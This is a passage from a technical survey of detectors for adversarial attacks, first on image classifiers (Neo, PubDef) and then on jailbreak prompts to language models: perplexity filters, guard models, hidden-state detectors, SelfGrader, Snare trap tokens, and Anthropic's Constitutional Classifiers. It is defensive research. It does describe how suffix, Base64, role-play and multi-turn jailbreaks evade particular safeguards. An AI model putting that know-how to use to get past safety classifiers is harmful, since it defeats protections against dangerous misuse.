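With opposite gradients, 44% to 49% of the iterative attacks transferred between the two models, more than between ordinary pairs. Opposite gradients should have blocked transfer even better, because a small step that lowers one model's confidence would raise the other's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients were not exactly opposite, and that a longer move may first raise the second model's confidence and then carry the picture past the peak into a region where that confidence falls.

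They did not build the detector or measure its detection rate. If it flagged every attack that fools only one model, it would still miss about one in eight of the iterative attacks prepared on one model of a perpendicular pair, and nearly three in ten for an ordinary pair. It could do somewhat better, because two fooled models may still give different wrong labels.

An attacker who has both defended models can step along the average of their gradients, and then needs only about twice the perturbation to affect both. A perturbation made on a third model, used as a surrogate, may also move the input along both gradients at once, especially if it relies on patterns that all models for the task have learned. The experiments did not include a third model, so they don't show how well disagreement between the defended models would detect such attacks.

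### How Neo compares a new model with a leaked one

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents Neo, the most thoroughly tested detector of this kind, which is designed for companies whose model has leaked. Someone who breaks into a company's server and copies its classifier can use the copy to prepare attacks. The company can train a replacement, but if it uses the same data, most attacks on the old model will work on the new one. Collecting new data may not be feasible. For example, one set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images took 20 years to assemble.

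Neo trains the replacement on the original data plus some "hidden" images unrelated to the task, which were artificial faces in the experiments. Each label gets its own group of similar faces, and each new version of the model gets different groups. Faces labeled "ship" for one version might be labeled "frog" for the next. The versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary pictures, but this training slightly shifts the model's responses to other inputs, including adversarial ones.

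An attack prepared on the leaked version is adjusted to that version's exact responses. If it also fools the replacement, it usually does so less convincingly. Neo looks for this gap. It takes the label y that the new model gives to the picture, and asks how well the same label fits each leaked version. The measure of fit is the loss

ℓ(F(x), y) = −ln p,

where p is the probability that model F gives to label y for picture x. A confident model has a loss near zero. The score is the largest difference between the new model's loss and that of any leaked version:

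Δ(x) = max over j of [ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(F_j(x), y)].

Suppose the new model gives an adversarial picture the wrong label "dog" with a probability of 0.20, which can be the highest of ten classes, and the leaked model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9999. The losses are 1.609 and 0.0001, so the score is about 1.61, which means the leaked model is five times as confident as the new one. For a clean picture of a dog, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.98, giving losses of 0.030 and 0.020 and a score of 0.01. As with MagNet, the operator sets the threshold using only clean pictures.

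A failed attack gets a low score. If the new model correctly answers "cat" with a probability of 0.90 and the leaked model gives "cat" only 0.0001, the losses are 0.11 and 9.21. The score is −9.1, so the filter lets the picture through. An operator who wants to identify the sender can still notice that the two models chose different labels.

The formula also limits which attacks Neo can detect. The leaked model's loss cannot fall below zero, so the score can never exceed the new model's loss. In the CIFAR-10 test, ordinary pictures scored below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, Neo could not flag any picture whose label the new model gives a probability above 61%, however the attacker made it. Neo therefore depends on the new model giving low confidence to transferred attacks, as it usually did in the tests.

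### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues also prove that the gap must exist in a simplified setting. They treat both models as straight lines near the adversarial picture, with the same slope but different heights, and use squared error as the loss. Let D be the difference in height and e the leaked model's error relative to the attacker's chosen label. The new model's error is then e + D, so the difference in loss is

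(e + D)² − e² = D(D + 2e).

The attacker has searched for a picture with a small loss on the leaked model, so e² is at most some small value γ, and e lies between −√γ and √γ. The difference in loss is therefore at least D(D − 2√γ). If e is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the difference exceeds

T = D(D + 2√γ − 4√γ · p)

with probability p. For D = 4√γ and p = 0.95, this gives T = 8.8γ. The larger the difference between the versions, the larger the gap, which is the reason for training them on different hidden images.

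In this simplified setting, all attacks fail to transfer only when D exceeds √γ′ + √γ, where γ′ is the largest loss at which the new model still gives the attacker's label. The theorem sets the threshold lower, at √γ′ − √γ, but its proof shows only that some attacks fail above that value. The guaranteed gap does not depend on this part of the theorem, but it does depend on the attacker fitting the leaked model closely. If D is less than 2√γ, the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. An attacker who accepts a worse fit might aim for e = −D/2, halfway between the two models, where the losses are equal. In one dimension, they would only need to guess whether the new model had moved up or down, but a real network can shift in very many directions.

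### One leak, and several

After one leak, Neo flagged at least 99.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 98.9% at 1%. The tests covered CIFAR-10, skin lesions, faces and ImageNet, with three attack algorithms designed to produce a particular wrong label. Without Neo, an average of 86.6% of the attacks worked on the next version. Neo is designed to ignore failed attacks, so the detection rates presumably refer to successful transfers. This makes them unusually strong evidence that a per-input detector can catch transferred attacks when the defender has the source model.

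Detection gets harder as more versions of the model leak. An attacker who has several versions can search for an image that fools all of them, but such an image fits each one less exactly. On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack's average score fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven, which is only slightly above the highest scores of ordinary images. With seven leaked versions, the detection rate fell to 81%.

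Shan and colleagues count how many leaks Neo can withstand before more than 20% of attacks both fool the new model and escape the filter. At a false positive rate of 5%, the average was between 7.1 and 7.9 leaks for the iterative attack, depending on the task, and between 8.7 and 10.9 for the other two algorithms. With no false positives, the average for the iterative attack was about four. In the same test, trapdoors withstood fewer than two leaks on average, even with a different trapdoor in each version, because an attack on several versions at once uses weaknesses they share and avoids the planted ones.

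A limit of 20% is generous to the defender, because an attacker who sends one picture still has up to a one-in-five chance of succeeding. That may be acceptable on a photo-sharing site but not for a door lock.

The filter must run every picture through every leaked version. After seven leaks, processing a picture took 35 milliseconds instead of 5 on CIFAR-10 and 91 instead of 13 on ImageNet, although a company could run the versions in parallel. The filter must also keep the leaked versions on its server, so a new attacker who breaks in gets all of them at once.

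A follow-up, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), chooses the hidden images deliberately instead of at random. The method trains 50 candidate versions, attacks each one using all the leaked versions, and deploys the one that resists best. For a simple classifier with a straight boundary, the paper defines transfer from one version to the next as the share of the first version's error region that the second also gets wrong. Two well-chosen versions of this classifier can have no errors in common. The guarantee weakens for longer sequences, and in the paper's example the upper limit on transfer from all earlier versions rises to 17% with four versions and 40% with eight.

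On CIFAR-10, the eighth version gave the attacker's label for 75.2% of attacks without Neo's filter and 22.5% with it, so the filter stopped about 70% of the successful transfers. Ding and colleagues report that the original Neo did considerably worse in the same test, so attacks on it must have succeeded well over 22.5% of the time after seven leaks. The 2022 paper reported that Neo could keep the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at or below 20% for about seven leaks. The two tests differed in some details, but the comparison suggests that the earlier count was optimistic.

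### Attackers who prepare for Neo

An attacker who knows how Neo works will want a picture that fits the leaked versions less closely but still fools the new one. Shan and colleagues tested several ways to make such a picture, giving the attacker the leaked versions, the filter's design, the generator of hidden images and 10% of the original training data. The table shows how many leaks Neo withstood on average against each method. The ranges cover the different tasks and settings.

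| What the attacker did | Leaks survived |
|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 7.1–7.9 |
| Resized the picture or dropped pixels at each step, or used a similar method | 6.3–7.3 |
| Stopped at a lower confidence | 6.7–7.7 |
| Used two weaker algorithms | at least 6.2 |
| Deleted some of the leaked models' weights and retrained them | down to about 5.5 |
| Tried to remove the hidden images' influence and added new ones | 5.4–8.3 |

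The first method matters most for ordinary transferred attacks because it includes random resizing and padding, which did well in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. It reduced the number of leaks survived by less than one. But these tests came before some of the strongest methods in that comparison and in Wang and colleagues' later one, such as the generators and learned transformations. If these newer methods also made unfamiliar models more confident in the wrong label, they would exploit the filter's blind spot.

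Another attacker first probed the filter to learn its threshold, then moved each picture away from its best position on the leaked model by about the amount that the filter allowed. Fewer than 36% of these pictures fooled the new model, but 37% of those that did also passed the filter, for an overall success rate of up to about 13%. Evading the filter lowers the rate of transfer, an effect that the general detectors' tests did not measure. In this case, the lower rate kept the attack below the 20% limit but still left it a considerable chance of success.

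Shan and colleagues expect others to find better attacks. The record of earlier detectors makes this likely, and the group's own trapdoors withstood every attack it had devised until Carlini broke them.

### When a stronger attack is easier to flag

Neo survived more leaks against the C&W attack and a variant of it than against the simpler iterative attack, and more when the attacker could make larger changes to the image. Shan and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to flag because they fit the leaked model more closely. The evidence is weaker for attacks strengthened by a longer search, where the CIFAR-10 results show no clear trend. Neo survived 7.3 leaks with 1 step, 6.9 with 10, and 7.1 with both 50 and 100.

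The trapdoor tests had a similar result. When Shan and colleagues raised the C&W attack's confidence setting from 0 to 50, the LID detector's detection rate fell below 2% on all four tasks. The trapdoor detector still caught at least 97% of attacks, and caught 100% at the highest settings. A higher setting makes the attack search harder, so it is more likely to find the planted shortcut instead of a minor weakness. This helps defenders because attackers often raise the confidence setting to make their attacks transfer.

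Sitatapatra's detector also did best against the attacks that fooled the target network most often, but simply because those attacks changed the picture so much that the network's activations became very large.

In all of these results, whether a stronger attack is easier for Neo to detect depends on which models it is stronger against. Fitting an attack more closely to the source model gives Neo more to detect, but an attack that works better on unfamiliar models relies less on the source model's peculiarities and gives Neo less. Random resizing improves transfer by reducing this reliance, and it made Neo slightly worse at detecting attacks.

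### Attacks from models outside the defender's control

Neo's protection depends on several assumptions about the attacker's source model. The company must notice the leak, since the filter can't compare a picture with a version the company still believes is secret. The attacker must have little of the original training data and no access to a similar model from elsewhere. Shan and colleagues consider this last assumption reasonable for a proprietary service.

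The last assumption fails for common tasks. Sitawarin and colleagues gathered 24 public models for each of three image collections and used 11 algorithms to prepare attacks on each model. The best of these 264 attacks reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 0% on all three collections. Neo's filter is not particularly likely to flag such an attack, because the attacker fitted the picture to neither the new model nor the leaked version. For example, if the new model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.58 and the leaked version gives it 0.60, the score is only 0.03.

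A company could in principle add the public models to Neo's list of leaked versions, since the formula needs only their probabilities for the same set of labels. But Neo's versions share their design and main training data, so they give similar probabilities for ordinary pictures. A public model might give a harmless photograph's label a probability of 0.99 where the target gives it 0.55. The score would then be 0.59, about the same as the average attack from seven leaked versions. The operator would have to raise the threshold and would miss more attacks. None of the papers discussed here tests this use of the formula.

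PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' own defence, instead trains the target on attacks from public models. The training minimises

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y),

where L is the classification error, x is the original picture with correct label y, xᵢ is the version altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. A weighted mixture works better than training a separate model against each attack. In a small example with four attacks, a defender who chose at random among four specialised models, using the best possible odds, could expect an accuracy of 73%. A single model trained on all four attacks had an accuracy of at least 90% against each.

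Three or four of the 24 public models were enough, as long as they had been trained in different ways, such as with ordinary training and with training against adversarial examples. Using all 24 raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about as much. On CIFAR-10, the model labelled 90.3% of pictures correctly under the worst attack it had trained on and 88.6% under the worst of all 264. The best earlier model reached 68.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell more, from 70.6% under familiar attacks to 63.0% under unfamiliar ones.

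This success suggests that attacks from different public models have a lot in common, which is why PubDef can resist attacks from models the defender never saw. Neo, by contrast, works because each attack also carries traces of the model that produced it. However, an attacker who trains a private surrogate may get around PubDef, and one who obtains the target's parameters can reduce PubDef's accuracy to zero.

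Like other hardened models, PubDef does not flag attacks. Running an ordinary model beside it could help detect them, since the two would disagree whenever an attack fooled only the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the models' error rates on unaltered pictures are 3.7% and 3.9%, so they could disagree on at most 7.6% of those pictures, causing false alarms. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 41%. The actual false alarm rates would be lower because the models share many errors, but nobody has measured them in these tests, and whether such a detector is practical depends on them.

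## Detectors for prompts to language models

A language model calculates how probable each piece of text is, given what came before, so a defender can measure how unusual a prompt is without training a detector. Other detectors classify a prompt by its meaning, or use the numbers a model produces while processing it. All of them can run before the model answers.

### How improbable the text is

An attacker who uses a surrogate's gradients to search for a suffix usually ends up with gibberish, because the search takes no account of how the text reads. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whether a filter can catch such suffixes by their perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

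PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

Suppose a 100-token prompt consists of an 80-token request with an average log-probability of −3 and a 20-token suffix with an average of −9. The average for the whole prompt is −4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67. The request alone has a perplexity of about 20 and the suffix alone about 8,100. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass the whole prompt, though it would catch the suffix by itself. The suffix is even harder to detect after a longer request. If the request had 980 tokens with the same average, the perplexity of the whole prompt would be about 23.

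Filters therefore also check short windows. A ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100 no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

Jain and colleagues prepared 20-token suffixes on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on five models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without a suffix, so that the filter would flag prompts because of the suffix rather than their subject. The table shows the results for ten-token windows. The ordinary prompts came from a public set of everyday instructions.

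| Model | Used to prepare the suffixes | Attacks that worked | Attacks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | yes | 79% | 100% | 14.8% |
| Guanaco | yes | 96% | 100% | 16.2% |
| Falcon | no | 70% | 100% | 3.9% |
| MPT | no | 12% | 100% | 7.1% |
| ChatGLM | no | 4% | 100% | 2.5% |

The Falcon row measures how well the filter detects successful transfers. The attacker prepared the suffixes without using Falcon, but 70% of them worked on it, and the filter flagged every suffix. Few of the image experiments report both the transfer success rate and the detection rate.

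The false positive rates are too high for blocking prompts outright. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

### Which suffixes transfer

The success rate of attacks transferred to other models varies widely. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) prepared suffixes on three open-weight models, using a method designed for transfer, and then tried them on seven others. The table gives the percentage of attacks that worked.

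| Target | Prepared on Qwen-2.5-7B | Prepared on Llama-3-8B | Prepared on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen2-14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 4 | 11 | 3 |

None of these targets is a current commercial model, so the rates may be different today.

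Llama-3-8B was the hardest of the three source models to attack directly with this method, at 38% success compared with 89% for Qwen and 81% for Vicuna, but the suffixes made on it transferred best on average. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that suffixes prepared on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack than Qwen 2.5, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama.

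Ball and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, and looked for properties that predict whether a suffix succeeds. Most of their data come from moving a suffix from one request to another on the same model. They examined transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

Their main measure uses the refusal direction. This is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, at one layer of the model. Moving the model's activations along this direction makes a refusal more likely. If a is the activation for a request alone, a′ the activation with the suffix added, and v the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

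Δ = a · v − a′ · v.

For example, if the suffix lowers the product from 8 to 3, the push is 5, and the model represents the harmful request more like a harmless one.

For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other factors at their average values. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to show a pattern. Within a single model, the push was the strongest predictor of success for three of the four models. For Vicuna, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

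These results suggest that a detector reading the target's hidden states should respond to successful transfers but not to many failed ones, as with images. But the push makes a harmful request look more harmless along the refusal direction, so a detector that only checks for signs of harm there could miss the suffixes that work.

### Attacks in fluent language

People also write attacks by hand, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or a false pretext. Such a prompt works through its meaning, so the writer doesn't need to fit the wording to any model's parameters, and the prompt has no string of improbable tokens. A pretext that works on one model often works on another, because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to follow instructions in similar ways. The prompt may also have no source model, in which case a detector can't make the kind of comparison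 that Neo makes between a new image classifier and a leaked one.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attacks succeeded. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that the model reads for a user. The filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against a readable one.

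Automated attacks can produce readable suffixes too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods, several of which aim for readable text. For comparison, they chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. Because of this matching, the perplexity of the whole prompt detected attacks about as well as chance, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. The best window size for each model gave AUCs between 0.77 and 0.91.

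Their own detector adds up small deviations that a fixed window might miss. It measures the model's uncertainty about the next token (the entropy of its predictions) and compares this with the usual level in the service's own fixed instructions. If Zₜ is the standardised deviation at token t, the running total is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and the detector flags the prompt when the total reaches a threshold. In ordinary text the deviations mostly cancel, so the total keeps returning to zero. A 20-token suffix with an average deviation of 0.8 brings it to about 16, even if no single token stands out.

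This raised the AUC on four of the six models, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on one. For Llama-2-7B, the published figures imply a detection rate of about 84% at a false positive rate of about 22%. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, so the false positive rate should be lower in ordinary traffic. The running total contributed more than the choice of entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues added up the tokens' improbability instead of entropy, the AUC on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92.

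The same user messages were scored with all six models, so many of the scores must have come from a model other than the one the attacker used to prepare the suffix. The detector's steady performance suggests that it can find the suffix's trace without the source model. But the results do not separate suffixes that would have worked on each model from those that would have failed.

### Classifiers trained on harmful prompts

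A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Researchers test Meta's Llama Guard most often, and companies use similar classifiers in live products. A guard model classifies text by its meaning, so it may catch fluent attacks. Its label also doesn't depend on which model the attacker used. But it may miss attacks that look unlike anything in its training data.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard blocked 72% of them when they were written in plain language, 50% when they were placed inside a role-playing template, 20% when they were embedded in program code, and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. With 100 prompts per attack, sampling error could shift each figure by up to ten percentage points, far too little to explain the drop.

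These attacks need no surrogate, since anyone can apply the same transformation to any request and send the result to any model. The test covered only the guard and didn't measure how many of the prompts would have misled a target. A model can answer a Base64 request only if it can decode it. Large models can often decode Base64 when a small guard can't, and proofs about the limits of prompt filters also rely on this kind of gap in ability.

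Llama Guard does better when the harmful request stays readable and the attacker only adds a suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested two versions of it on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 contained adversarial suffixes. The older version caught 85% and the newer one 67%, both at a false positive rate of about 1%. Some of the suffixes were designed with the guard in mind, so these figures may understate its performance against attackers who don't know about it.

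Standard tests can hide this weakness. Researchers often pool several collections of prompts and split the pool at random, so the classifier is trained and tested on prompts from the same collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) instead keeps one whole collection out of training and tests on that, and classifiers of malicious prompts did much worse than with the random split. The paper also warns that even a classifier that does equally well on both tests may fail in use, because new attacks appear and ordinary traffic changes.

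Du and colleagues attacked three open-weight models with and without detectors, so the drop in the success rate shows what share of otherwise successful attacks each detector stopped. The table pools results from the three models. WildGuard is another guard model, trained on both adversarial and plain prompts.

| Attack | Worked with no detector | Stopped by perplexity filter | Stopped by Llama Guard | Stopped by WildGuard |
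|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix (GCG) | 35% | 85% | 65% | 100% |
| Readable suffix (AutoDAN) | 46% | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| Suffix designed for transfer | 69% | 45% | 47% | over 99% |
| Random search (JSAA) | 85% | 0% | 53% | 100% |

The perplexity filter stopped an average of 45% of the successful attacks that used suffixes designed for transfer, but it stopped 99% of those on Vicuna and only 7% of those on Qwen. A method designed for transfer therefore doesn't always produce gibberish.

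WildGuard looks nearly perfect here, but the comparison gives no false positive rates for the guard models, and all the attacks add a suffix to a readable request. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard on a wider range of attacks. WildGuard let through 50% of requests that an attack had broken up and reworded, and 81% of requests in a multilingual collection.

### Flagging whatever is unfamiliar

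AdaptiveGuard responds to this problem by looking for prompts unlike those in its training data. It uses a small language model, GPT-2, trained to separate safe from unsafe requests. Like Lee and colleagues' image detector, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, here the average for safe or unsafe prompts. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

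It flagged 95.5% of 1,050 prompts from ten kinds of attack, including the three that had defeated Llama Guard. The published precision implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of 954 plainly worded prompts. Two-thirds of the 954 were harmful requests, so the rate for harmless prompts alone could be higher or lower.

The result is encouraging for attacks that a defender hasn't seen, with two reservations. First, training also used about 17,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) from another collection as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Second, the familiar prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, so the detector might react to length or format and flag a long letter or a page of harmless code. The test did not include a separate set of harmless prompts like these.

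After flagging an unfamiliar prompt, AdaptiveGuard updates its classifier to treat similar prompts as unsafe. It typically needed two updates to reach its best performance on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard trained in the same way. But the experiment used only real attacks for these updates. In a live service, false alarms would also be used in the updates, and the guard could learn to block harmless users who write unusually.

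### Signals in the model's hidden states

Other detectors use the target model's hidden states, meaning its activations as it reads the prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes several. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states align with a direction associated with refusal words such as "sorry". JBShield looks for two directions, one that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones. It flags a prompt only if both signals are strong. The second direction differs for each family of attacks, so the defender has to know in advance which family to expect.

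Derya and Sunar's own detector, RTV, needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at several layers and several positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. A suffix may weaken the refusal signal at some layers and leave it strong at others, a combination that neither kind of ordinary prompt produces. RTV addresses the difficulty with the push because it detects this inconsistency and not just signs of harm.

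RTV reached an AUC of 0.99 on suffixes fitted directly to Llama-3-8B, the model it monitored. Ball and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it would also detect successful transfers, since these also tend to push the target away from refusal. It is unknown whether a transferred suffix does this as evenly across the layers as one fitted to the target.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a light classifier on a model's hidden states and on the outputs of its attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. The training prompts come from one labelled collection. The paper tests the resulting defence on 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreak prompts from a collection that people had circulated online. These jailbreak prompts are closer to the attacks that pass from model to model in practice, but the paper leaves optimised suffixes for later work.

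Attackers who tailor their attacks to a detector have often evaded detectors of all these kinds, so high detection rates in ordinary tests do not imply robustness. Derya and Sunar reach the same conclusion.

### Grading a prompt by the model's output scores

SelfGrader, developed by Zhang and colleagues, asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is, from 0 to 100. It doesn't let the model write out an answer. Instead it reads the scores that the model gives to the 101 possible numbers, turns them into probabilities pᵥ, and calculates the average grade

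s = Σ v · pᵥ.

Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, keeps information that a single written answer would lose. If the model gives a probability of 0.55 to a grade of 40 and 0.45 to a grade of 90, the most likely answer is 40, but the weighted average is 62.5.

The detector also asks how benign the prompt is and combines the two grades:

S = ½ s₊ + ½ (100 − s₋),

where s₊ is the grade for maliciousness and s₋ the grade for benignness. It blocks the prompt if S exceeds 50. A harmless question about poisons might get 60 for maliciousness but 85 for benignness, for a total of 37.5, and pass. A disguised request with grades of 70 and 20 would score 75.

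Removing the question about benignness raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%, and removing the question about maliciousness raised the share of attack prompts that got through from 2.5% to 48.5%. The instructions also include graded examples, and leaving these out let 70% of the attack prompts through.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough suitable examples, the grade stays within a fixed distance of the ideal one. But that distance includes 100 times the model's error in following the examples. An error of 0.1 would allow the grade to be 10 points off, so the proof guarantees little when the model misunderstands an attack.

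The main test used six collections of attacks on Llama-3-8B, which also served as the grader. The collections included human-written prompts, optimised suffixes, multilingual requests and attacks spread over several conversation turns. The table shows averages over the six collections.

| Detector | Attack prompts let through | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 93.7% | 9.5% |
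| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Llama Guard blocked 30% of the attack prompts but reduced successful attacks by only 8%. Llama-3-8B would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. Many of the successful attacks that Llama Guard missed were spread over several turns, but it also did worse on successful attacks among human-written prompts, blocking 44% of all those prompts but only 22% of the successful ones.

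SelfGrader stopped about 99% of the successful attacks. Many of the prompts were not fitted to Llama-3-8B, so this is good evidence about attacks that transfer because of their wording. It is weaker evidence about suffixes optimised on a surrogate, because the results do not separate suffixes by the model used to prepare them. Its false positive rate of 1.9% is lower than that of Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter, but still too high for a person to check every flag on a busy service.

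### Tokens planted for attackers to find

Snare, Du and colleagues' own defence, changes the target model to make attacks easier to recognise, much as trapdoors do for image classifiers. The defender picks 100 "trap tokens" that rarely occur in ordinary text, then trains the model further so that searches for a harmful suffix tend to move towards these tokens, and suffixes containing them usually fail to produce a harmful answer.

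The detector simply counts trap tokens. For a prompt P, the score is

Φ(P) = (number of trap tokens in P) / (number of tokens in P).

Du and colleagues set the threshold from ordinary prompts, and it came out at zero, so a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt. The detector flagged about 0.2% of ordinary texts on Qwen and Llama, and about 5% on Vicuna, where it has to match strings of characters instead of tokens.

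In 1,500 attempts with five attack methods, 124 attacks succeeded and the detector traced 109 of them, or 88%. It traced all 91 successful attacks from the method called "Transfer", but only 18 of the 33 from the other four methods combined.

The attacker almost certainly prepared the suffixes behind the 91 out of 91 result on the defended model itself, so the result is not good evidence about transferred attacks. "Transfer" is the name of the attack method, the same one used for the table of seven targets above. Du and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the defended model repeatedly while searching, and they list suffixes from undefended models as untraceable. Elsewhere they state that suffixes prepared on a defended model always fail on that model, which seems to contradict the 91 successes. Their usual success rate probably counts only attacks that escape tracing, which would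 explain the discrepancy.

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues used the original version of each model as a surrogate to prepare suffixes, then sent them to the version defended by Snare. None succeeded, so the extra training had blocked these attacks and left nothing for the detector to catch. They do not report results for the harder case, in which the suffix comes from an unrelated model. If such a suffix worked, it would contain a trap token only by chance, so the detector would probably miss it.

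Snare might be more useful for detecting transferred attacks if the defender planted its trap tokens in the surrogate. Suffixes prepared on the defended Qwen and Vicuna models remained traceable when Du and colleagues sent them to other models. Those from Qwen succeeded in 51% of attempts against Yi-1.5-9B and 21% against Gemini-2.0-Flash. A company that publishes open-weight models could plant trap tokens in them and look for those tokens in prompts to its commercial models. An attacker could avoid this by choosing another company's model as the surrogate. The paper also lists suffixes from the defended Llama-3-8B as untraceable, and it gives no detection rate for Qwen or Vicuna.

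## Evidence from deployed systems and public attack contests

A few companies have published results for classifiers that screen live traffic, and organisers of public contests have collected attacks from thousands of people competing for prizes. Both sources have more realistic attackers than most laboratory tests, but neither was designed to measure how well detectors catch transferred attacks.

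### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting its Claude models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier, the system's only per-input detector, reads the prompt. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

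Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for practical use.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the input classifier's contribution by replaying a random tenth of the participants' prompts under different protections. About 14% worked against the model's safety training alone, 2% once an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though in a system with a very high refusal rate. An improved pair of classifiers let through even fewer while refusing about 1.74% of live traffic.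 The participants had not prepared their attacks against this improved version, so the result is somewhat like a test of transfer between versions of a detector, though not between target models.

A version limited to chemical weapons had smaller drawbacks. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 live conversations, or about 19 conversations. In a week-long public demonstration reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions across more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

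*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A test of the model's internal activations screens all traffic using very little compute. It sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The table compares this design with earlier ones. A serious success is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

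| Design | Serious successes / attempts | Live queries refused | Added computation (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation test, then a large classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

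Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as the model itself, a large saving. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the third design's success rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two serious successes, so the single one observed doesn't show that the final design is harder to beat.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks. Under either definition, the false positive rate can hardly be much higher than 0.05%. That is half the 0.1% false positive rate in the earlier example of rare attacks, where about 9% of flags were correct.

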